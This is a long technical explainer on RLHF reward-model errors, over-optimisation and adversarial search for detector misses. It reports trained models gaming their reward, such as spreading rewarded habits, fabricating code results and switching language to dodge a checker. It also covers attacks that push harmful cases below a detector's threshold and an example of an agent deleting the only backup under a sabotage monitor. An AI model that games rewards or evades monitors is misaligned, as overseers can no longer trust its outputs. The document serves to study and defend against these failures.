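In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the standard way to turn these choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that the rater prefers output y⁺ to output y⁻ at σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the reward model's scores for the two outputs and σ is the sigmoid. If y⁺ is the output the rater picked, training minimises

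L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

This loss is cross-entropy applied to the gap between two scores. Its gradient is σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 1 with respect to the preferred output's score, and the negative of that with respect to the other score. If a bad output scores 0.5 above a good one and the rater picks the good one, the loss is 0.97 and the gradients are −0.62 for the good output and +0.62 for the bad one, so training raises the good output's score and lowers the bad one's.

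Comparisons show only how outputs rank against each other. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score measures how acceptable an output is only relative to the alternatives. If both outputs in a pair are bad, training still raises the score of the one the rater prefers.

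If an output never enters a comparison, its score depends entirely on the features it shares with labelled outputs. If the policy produces a bad output once in 1,000 samples, the chance that 500 random samples contain none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. Good outputs can be missed in the same way. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that sampling that relies on the policy's own randomness may never produce the best output if the policy gives it a small probability.

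### How training spreads one error and hides the other

Developers usually train the policy to maximise its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy that achieves the maximum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A small β magnifies any error in the reward r.

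The table applies this formula to two separate errors. In the first, a bad output starts at 0.1% of samples and the reward model scores it 0.5 above all the others, although it should score no higher than they do. In the second, a good output starts at 10% of samples and the reward model scores it 0.5 below all the others, although it should score at least as high.

| β | Overrated bad output, from 0.1% | Underrated good output, from 10% |
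|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.90% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.075% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.0005% |

At β = 0.1, exp(0.5/0.1) is about 148, so the bad output's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.148. Dividing by the total weight, 0.999 + 0.148, gives 13%. A new batch of 500 samples would then contain about 65 bad outputs, which raters would be very unlikely to overlook. But if the team labelled samples only before training, nobody compares the new ones, and the bad output becomes more common without being labelled.

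The underrated output, by contrast, becomes rarer with training. Before training, 500 samples would contain about 50 examples of it. After training at β = 0.1, there is a 69% chance that they would contain none, and at β = 0.05 the output almost never appears. Fresh labels do little to correct its rating because the policy so rarely produces it, just as a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid their loans.

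The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual training method, and shows that an output's own contribution to the update is proportional to its current probability. An error on a sufficiently rare output therefore has almost no effect within a fixed training time. In the simplest version of their model, an output that starts a hundred times rarer takes roughly a hundred times as long to become common. They also found that underrating an output usually does no harm unless it was the best available.

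Their proofs cover simple policies and a single prompt. In a neural network, outputs share features, so an error about a general pattern can spread through many outputs. For language models that use another model as a judge, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes errors tied to a form of answer, which spread beyond the training set, from errors tied to one answer, which stay within it.

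### Over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the policy's reward but lowers its real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters. They trained reward models of several sizes on 90,000 comparisons, and then used each to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

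R = d(a − b·log d),

which rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. The value of a was the same for every size of reward model, so b alone determined how far the policy could move before further training did harm. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the study also varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for it.

Newer reward systems show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from checking medical answers against lists of criteria. On a different set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the imperfect proxy score kept rising to 72%. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the usual training curves, for reward and KL divergence, do not reveal such a decline. In the example above at β = 0.1, the average reward rises and the KL divergence is only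 about 0.5 nats, as would be expected in a successful run.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. When they trained the same kind of model to write stories, nearly all its stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Raters who compare single replies could easily leave such a habit uncorrected, because one "Okay" is harmless.

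*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. The researchers trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using a program that marked each answer right or wrong. With accurate marking, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. They then introduced one error at a time into the marking.

| Planted error | Effect on real accuracy |
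|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Much slower progress, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

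The paper treats correctness as the positive class, so it calls a wrongly accepted answer a false positive, though for a detector of bad outputs the same error is a false negative. Wrongly accepted answers did far more damage than wrongly rejected ones. By about step 50, the program was accepting nearly every wrong answer in the close-answer test, which left almost no signal to learn from. In the "python" test, the models wrote code and made up its results.

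Wrong rejections did little harm here partly because the models could express correct answers in another way. When the program rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. If a reward model underrates every good answer to some kind of question, the model being trained has no such alternative, and Egashira and colleagues note that training on that kind of question can achieve nothing.

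The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. Accepting close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, produced fewer misses at the start than accepting both, but led to worse results because all the errors pushed the model in the same direction.

A reward model can also fail to recognise a fault without favouring it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, both families of open models. Neither reward model could tell true statements from false ones. The Qwen-based model scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty, and the policies trained with it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. Policies trained with the Llama-based model left 67% and 98% of factual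 questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

Both reward models also gave about the same score to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion and to answers that did not. Such answers hardly became more common during training, as the formula predicts, because an output gains probability from its alternatives only if it scores higher than they do. Training does not make this kind of miss easier to find, because the miss stays about as common as it was.

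### Labelling the policy's current outputs

The table compares four remedies for the two errors.

| Remedy | Overrated bad output | Underrated good output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling new samples in every round | Found once it is common | Found only if the policy still produces it | New labels and retraining each round |
| Ensemble or uncertainty penalty | Held back if the reward models disagree | May lose more reward if unfamiliar | Training and running several reward models |
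| Exploratory comparisons | Found earlier | Found if it still appears occasionally | Many extra samples for each label |
| Early stopping | Kept rarer, not corrected | Kept more common, not corrected | Separate evaluation and lost improvement |

Wolf and colleagues tested the first remedy over four rounds. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of current outputs for 1,000 instructions. The team then trained a new reward model and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

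Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. The worked example suggests one reason. Once new labels have made a bad output rare, the latest samples no longer include it, so a reward model trained only on them could overrate it again. However, keeping all the comparisons makes the training set larger with every round.

Restarting from the original policy in each round also worked better than continuing from the previous round's policy. Policies that were not reset over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had newer labels.

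A team could also draw some of each round's pairs from the starting policy. At β = 0.1, 250 samples from the current policy would contain about 32 examples of the overrated bad output, and 250 from the starting policy would contain about 25 examples of the underrated good one. If the team took all 500 from either policy, it would probably miss one of the errors.

New labels can still reproduce a reward model's old errors. Baldo and colleagues used a language model to list 20 habits that their reward model encouraged, then retrained it on about 15,000 additional pairs in which the preferred reply showed none of them. Further training again raised the reward while performance on a separate counselling benchmark declined, mostly because of new habits. They had chosen the preferred replies partly for their high scores from the old reward model, so the additional pairs could correct the listed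 habits but also passed on other errors in those scores.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61% after retraining, although its training data had changed considerably. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that an evaluation based on the starting policy's samples is unreliable if the trained policy concentrates on outputs that were rare in those samples. Shang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's real improvement stayed below 0.4, even with accuracy measures designed to ignore harmless errors.

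### Labelling during a training run

A bad output can spread widely before a round of training ends, so some methods add labels while the policy is still changing. In another experiment, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 recent outputs every five steps and describe any bad habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A second model then checked every new output for the listed habits, and each one it found lowered the reward by 0.5 points. The counselling model ended with a benchmark score of 3.80, compared with 3.37 without the penalties. The method can only respond to habits that already appear in the samples. For example, replies beginning with "Okay" kept spreading until a penalty covered them.

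Wang and colleagues instead audited outputs at random. They replaced the reward model's score for each audited output with a gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the output by more than a set tolerance. They reduced the penalty as the audit rate rose, keeping the product of the two constant. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the final policy's answers to those of the starting policy.

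| Training condition | Outputs audited | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% |
| Rare audits, heavy fines | 2% | 67.2% |
| Moderate audits and fines | 5% | about 71% |
| Frequent audits, light fines | 20% | 71.4% |
| Audits of outputs on which two reward models disagreed | 8.2% | 73.1% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores, no audits | 0% | 61.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, probably in part because a few very large penalties dominated the updates. Targeted audits had the highest win rate, but they used more labels than planned because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. Random and targeted selection produced roughly equal gains per thousand audits. Targeting also misses errors that both reward models share. There was weak, statistically inconclusive evidence that outputs were clustering just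 below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit.

Models supplied the gold labels, so these audit rates look more affordable than they would with human labelers. Auditing 5% of the run's 307,200 outputs takes about 15,000 labels.

Egashira and colleagues tested a similar remedy, using accurate marking at regular intervals during training. Where the models had merely stopped improving too early, accurate marking in one step out of ten mostly solved the problem. In the "python" test, accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and only accurate marking in every second step prevented the collapse. The models usually kept the word or habit that the faulty program rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

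### Ensembles and exploratory comparisons

An ensemble uses several reward models to find outputs whose scores are uncertain. The developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement between models. If one of five reward models overrates the bad output in the worked example by 0.5 and the others score it correctly, the average is 0.1 too high. At β = 0.1, the output makes up 0.27% of samples instead of 13%. If all five models share the error, it still makes up 13%.

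Experiments with ensembles have had mixed results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed them for cases where larger reward models or more data are impractical. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging 70-million-parameter reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using only the latest, although ensembles of larger models did better. In Wang and colleagues' test, taking the lower of two scores gave a worse result than using no remedy, and answers grew to 728 tokens. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* attributes the limits of ensembles partly to errors that their members share.

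Training on more comparisons helped more consistently. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, a policy produced 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. According to the gold score, 42% of the apparent improvement was not real when the reward model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, and 17% when it was trained on 80,000.

An uncertainty penalty can also lower the score of a good but unfamiliar output, which makes the policy abandon it sooner. Exploratory preference collection uses the same uncertainty to decide what to label. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original form of RLHF did this by asking raters about the comparisons on which an ensemble disagreed most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes two further rules. One picks the pair with the widest confidence interval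 for the predicted preference. The other chooses both outputs by Thompson sampling, described earlier for classifiers.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested exploratory collection at Google DeepMind on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted which response a rater would prefer in every pair, and the researchers requested a label for the pair whose predictions varied most across the ensemble. They updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000 labels collected in advance.

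Part of that gain came from continual updating, since a version that chose pairs at random also did much better than the ordinary method. A larger reward model simulated the raters, so the experiment did not include human inconsistency. The paper extrapolates from these runs to project that a million labels could be as effective as a billion.

Choosing from 16 responses helps with rare outputs, but only by a limited amount. Over 20,000 prompts, the policy would write 320,000 responses, of which about 320 would show a fault that occurs once in 1,000. Labelling two random responses per prompt would cover about 40 of them, so perfect selection could find only eight times as many. A good output that training had reduced to 0.0005% of responses would appear fewer than two times, and the method cannot be used to label outputs that the policy never writes.

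### Stopping early

Early stopping limits how far an error spreads but produces no label for it. It also requires a quality measure other than the reward. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling run without penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, so choosing the best checkpoint would have recovered 0.32 points. But the run with penalties peaked at 3.92, higher than early stopping alone could have achieved.

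The gold score does not always have a clear peak. In Wang and colleagues' main runs, it levelled off instead of collapsing, while 41% to 66% of the total gain in reward was not real. An average score can also hide rare but dangerous outputs. If a fault grows from 0.1% to 1% of outputs and each case scores a full point lower, the average falls by only 0.009. A team watching for a decline would probably keep training.

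## Searching for misses with adversarial examples

Random review seldom finds the rarest misses. If one kind of harmful exchange gets past the detector once in ten million exchanges, a team that reviews a random 1,000 of the million unflagged exchanges each day would take about 27 years on average to find an example. Testing before release has the same problem. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that a tester needs at least 1/ε random trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε.

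In adversarial sampling, people or programs write cases meant to be harmful but to score low, and the team trains the detector on those that succeed. This can uncover a kind of miss before any user has tried it, but finding fifty such cases is weak evidence of how often users will produce them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that an optimised search can find cases too rare ever to occur in practice and still overlook others by looking in the wrong place.

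### The loop and its objective

One round of adversarial sampling has five steps.

1. Propose cases that may be harmful and that the detector may pass. The proposers can be red-teamers, as they were for Constitutional Classifiers++, or a language model.
2. Label each case by a standard that does not depend on the detector.
3. Keep the harmful cases that score below the threshold.
4. Retrain the detector on these together with the older data.
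5. Search the retrained detector again, with at least one method that earlier rounds did not use.

Let H(x) be the probability that case x is harmful by the independent standard, and D(x) the detector's score, both between 0 and 1. The search tries to maximise

H(x) − λ·D(x),

where λ sets how much a low score counts. The table uses λ = 1.

| Case | H | D | H − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful, caught | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
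| Clearly harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Clearly harmful, missed | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A search that only minimised D would return harmless text. If the labels came from the detector itself, H would equal D and every case would score zero. Even with a good standard, the ambiguous case ranks highest until the search finds a clear miss, so it makes sense to require, say, H ≥ 0.9 before counting a case as a miss.

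When a known harmful case is rewritten to lower its score, the easiest way is often to remove whatever made it harmful, so each rewrite needs to be labeled again. Keeping the old label sets H to 1 for every rewrite, and the search then depends only on D. The team records ambiguous or harmless rewrites as misses, and retraining on them teaches the detector to flag such text.

### Outcomes, motives and unreliable judges

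An independent label is easiest to get when the harm is an observable outcome. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, counts an attack as successful only if a specified effect occurs when the agent runs, not if the agent merely reads malicious content. In manual checks of equal numbers of successes and failures, the automatic verdicts were right 94% of the time for the cases used to build the data set and 98% for the final evaluation. Every error was a reported success in which the effect had not occurred. Someone should therefore check each reported success before the team trains on it, even when the harm is observable.

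Motives are much harder to label. Suppose a monitor is meant to detect deliberate sabotage, and an agent tidying a server writes that nobody will be able to undo its changes, then deletes the only backup. A search for versions that the monitor scores low would soon remove the agent's statement, which was the evidence of intent. Without it, the deletion could be an honest mistake, so a reviewer reading the record cannot tell whether the low score is a miss.

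The record may also not establish the agent's motive. If a red-teamer wrote the record, or told a cooperative model to play the role, it is unclear whose motive the label describes. A team can avoid this problem by testing whether the monitor catches the deletion of backups, whatever the reason for it. A team that does need to detect motives could accept only cases that a panel of experts unanimously calls deliberate, but that would leave the subtler ones untested.

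*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that the accuracy of an automatic judge of harmful text has no clear meaning until someone has defined what counts as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels of outputs produced under attack, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for harmless outputs that the judge had called harmful. Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

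The human labellers saw only outputs that a separate automatic judge had rated harmful. This filter removed most of the easy refusals, so the four judges would probably do better on a full set of outputs. It also made the audit's own feedback one-sided, because the labellers never saw harmful outputs that the separate judge had missed.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used simulators, which supplied the independent label automatically. One set of agents drove a car and failed if the car hit a wall. Another kept a humanoid figure standing and failed if the figure fell. By the end of training, a typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to teach a model what failures look like.

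But earlier versions of the same agents had failed far more often, and the training logs contained those failures. The researchers trained a network on the logs to predict failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The first three rows of the table show medians over five agents. The last two show how many trials it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

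| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Trials to estimate the rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Trials to estimate the rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

They also tried rerunning the situations that had caused failures during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent. An agent can learn to handle the situations it trained on and still fail in others. Similarly, a detector that passes a retest on its old misses may still miss other cases.

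The method depends on weak agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. For a detector, the equivalent would be a predictor trained on the misses of earlier or smaller versions. That predictor would help little with a kind of harm that only the latest version misses.

### Adversarial training of an injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, ran the full loop with people searching for misses. Their classifier read a short story excerpt and a one-sentence continuation, and had to reject the continuation if it introduced an injury. After training it on 166,210 labelled snippets, the researchers at Redwood Research attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote misses by hand, a language model then paraphrased these, and in the third round contractors used a tool that suggested changes. Human labellers judged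 the results. For the final evaluation, two people who had not written the snippet labelled it, and a third settled any disagreement.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a miss, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. A random test of 100,033 ordinary snippets could not show this improvement, because each version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. The earlier versions also missed most of the examples that the final version missed, so these were probably old weaknesses rather than side effects of retraining.

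The false-positive rate was 25.5% before adversarial training and 24.5% after. But the researchers chose a new threshold for each version of the classifier, so these figures do not show how retraining would change the rate at a fixed threshold. They could tolerate such a high rate because the story generator wrote another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one. At a million exchanges a day, that rate would produce about 250,000 false alarms.

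Later finds were also less clear-cut. The worst example in a sample against the first classifier described the loss of a hand, while the worst against the last only implied that a character's father had died in the past. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases once clear ones became hard to find, as expected from the objective above. But when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers using different strategies, they found clearer injuries. The extra minutes are therefore a better measure of how hard the task had become for those contractors than of how many serious misses were left.

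### Automated search

Ziegler and colleagues failed to train a language model to do the searching, but later groups have succeeded. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, have a generator rewrite labelled examples in several languages. They reward it when the classifier gets the rewrite wrong, add the misclassified rewrites to the training data, retrain the classifier from scratch and repeat. Formally, the classifier minimises and the generator maximises

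E[−log p(y | x)] − β·KL,

where p(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the original example's label y, and the KL term keeps the generator near its starting point, as in RLHF. The best generator for a given classifier produces x with a probability proportional to

g₀(x) · p(y | x)^(−1/β),

where g₀ is the starting generator. With β = 1, a harmful rewrite that the classifier scores 0.01 is weighted by 100, and one that it scores 0.4 by only 2.5. The search therefore favours confident misses, which uncertainty sampling would never select. But a rewrite that has lost its harmful content, and that the classifier correctly scores 0.01, is also weighted by 100. Deng and colleagues gave the generator separate instructions for safe and unsafe examples to preserve the labels, and filtered its output. Without such checks the objective would actively collect labelling errors.

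They prove that the two models converge to an equilibrium, and their small classifier beat the best existing ones by nearly 10% on English benchmarks. The proof covers only text that the generator can write at the start, since a case with zero initial probability, g₀(x) = 0, stays at zero whatever the classifier does. Letting the generator move further from its starting point can make its text worse. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a generator that drifted too far produced long strings of repeated words. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a Chinese-language safety classifier, scores the quality of each generated case and combines that score with the true label and the classifier's prediction to sort cases by difficulty.

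In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second reward model as the independent standard. They train a policy to maximise R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ is the second model's score, and they require R₁ to be above the average for ordinary answers. With λ = 2, an answer that scores 2 on the first model and −1 on the second earns a reward of 4. If both models wrongly give a bad answer a score of 2, the reward is −2, so the search avoids errors that the models share. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) makes the same criticism of a system that uses one classifier to find another's gaps.

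The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. In a simulation with a gold reward model as the final judge, every attack on the test prompts produced an answer that the target model rated above average and the gold model rated far below it. Ordinary over-optimisation produced such answers in 1.3% of cases. The researchers added about 1,000 of the answers they found to the training data in each round, always as the worse answer in a pair, and after two rounds the search stopped working. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, which is good evidence that the repair helped. These results don't show whether a different search would still have succeeded.

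### Overfitting to one style of attack

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested how well training against one style of attack protects against others. The first three columns show how often a reward model scored an edited bad answer above a good one. The last column shows how often inserting an irrelevant sentence raised a good answer's score.

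| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

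Each kind of training worked best, or close to it, against its own attack. Combined training worked well against all three styles it included, but the success rate of swaps suggested by a language model, which no training run included, fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. The attacks could run for up to 512 steps, and the average number these swaps needed rose from 49 to 83. The model would have looked far more robust to a tester who gave up after a few dozen steps, and Tamber and colleagues warn that small search budgets are misleading for this reason. Because the attack left out of training still succeeded so often, it makes sense to reserve at least one style of attack for testing only.

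Retraining a detector on the misses found this way can also raise its false-positive rate, because the new cases are all harmful. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy fine-tuning made its detector flag more harmless inputs. Raising the threshold to compensate might make the detector miss harmful exchanges it used to catch.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained with harmless counterparts for every harmful subcategory. These 155,769 counterparts keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent, which should discourage the kind of shortcut that Karne found with indirect wording. When a search finds only a few misses, the rest of the training data matters even more. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Using many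 negative examples worked better on average than balancing the two classes. Adding variants written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but adding too many made the probes worse.

### Turning finds into a traffic rate

The share of proposals that turn out to be misses measures how good the search is. To estimate how often misses occur in traffic, a team has to correct for the search's preferences. Let p(x) be the frequency of case x in traffic, q(x) its frequency among the search's proposals, and m(x) equal 1 if x is a miss and 0 otherwise. The rate of misses in traffic is

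M = Σ p(x)·m(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · m(x).

The second sum uses importance weighting. It averages over the search's own proposals, with each miss weighted by w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and gives the right rate on average if q(x) is above zero for every miss that occurs in traffic. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares the advantage of this method to that of adversarial training, since both find positive examples sooner by narrowing the range of inputs.

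Suppose the 40 daily misses in the running example come from two kinds of exchange, and the search makes 1,000 proposals.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Share of that kind that are misses | 3% | 10% |
| Misses per day | 30 | 10 |
| Share of proposals | 50% | 10% |
| Misses the search finds | 15 | 10 |
| Weight of each find | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The search finds 25 misses in 1,000 proposals, a rate of 2.5%. The weighted total is 15 × 0.002 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.04. Dividing this by 1,000 gives the expected rate of 0.004%, or 40 misses per million exchanges.

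If the search never proposes kind B, the estimate is 30, and nothing in the data shows that this is too low. Proposing kind B very rarely is hardly better. If it makes up 0.1% of proposals, each one found has a weight of 0.1 and adds 100 misses a day to the estimate. About nine searches in ten would find none and report roughly 30, while most of the rest would report about 130. The average over many searches is still 40, but a team usually runs only one.

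Uesato and colleagues could use these weights because the simulator defined p(x) and they controlled q(x). They show that the most efficient search tests each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its chance of failure. If two situations are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, the search tests that one 10 times as often. They also suggest running random tests alongside the search in case the predictor overlooks some failures, which at worst doubles the work.

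Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for a conversation that a red-teamer invented, so the team cannot calculate its weight. Misses found this way are useful for training and for showing that a kind of miss exists, but the team cannot use them to estimate a rate. Weighted sampling from stored traffic avoids this problem because the team sets the selection probabilities itself.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

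Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the risk of rare language model failures without searching for them. A model can answer the same request in different ways, so each request has an elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a test produces no bad answers, some of its requests may have a higher p than others. The researchers convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given ψ falls roughly along a straight line as ψ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

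In a simplified example, the riskiest 1% of requests have a p of at least 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 0.01. −log p is a third lower at the second threshold, 4.6 instead of 6.9. The straight line implies that −log p falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have a p of about 0.046, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.13.

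The researchers forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method depends heavily on ten data points and assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones. A team could probably extend the method to a model and its detector together by counting only harmful answers that the detector passes, though each answer would again need an independent label.

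Even rarer events need other methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated the chance that small models would output a particular token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance-weighted searches over input text often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so they returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead searched the model's internal activations and split the event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before.

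The method often beat its strongest rival when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The rival tended to overestimate, so it could do better under scoring that penalized underestimates heavily. A team deciding whether a system is safe enough to release might prefer the rival for that reason, but the method's less biased estimates would be more useful for deciding where to send a few reviewers.

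## Estimating the number of misses from a sample

To estimate how often misses occur in traffic, a team has to review a sample of unflagged exchanges drawn with known selection probabilities. It can also use these reviews for exploration, as long as it records how it chose each case.

Alarms alone are not enough, because the 60 harmful exchanges that the team in the running example confirmed are compatible with almost any recall.

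Overall accuracy doesn't show how many harmful items a detector misses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define the term. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that it should mean precision and recall. They built a keyword filter for toxic comments that classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly, because most were harmless, but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

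### Verification bias

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Patients with an abnormal screening result usually have a biopsy, and few others do. A study that calculates a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from the biopsied patients alone has verification bias, which makes it overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the test clears, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

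Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among biopsied | Estimated diseased in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Based on the biopsied patients alone, the estimated sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. The standard Begg-Greenes correction applies the disease rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Five cases among the 40 biopsied patients with negative scans become an estimated 50 among all 400 patients with negative scans, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 67/117, or 57%.

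The correction is very unstable when biopsies find few missed cases. If the 40 had included two diseased patients instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the patients it verified was a false negative. One false negative would have reduced the figure to 70%.

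The method also assumes that only the scan result affects who has a biopsy. If doctors also send patients with worrying symptoms, the 40 are sicker than the other 360 and the estimate is too low. A safety team would make the same mistake if it mixed user-reported exchanges into its sample and treated the whole sample as random.

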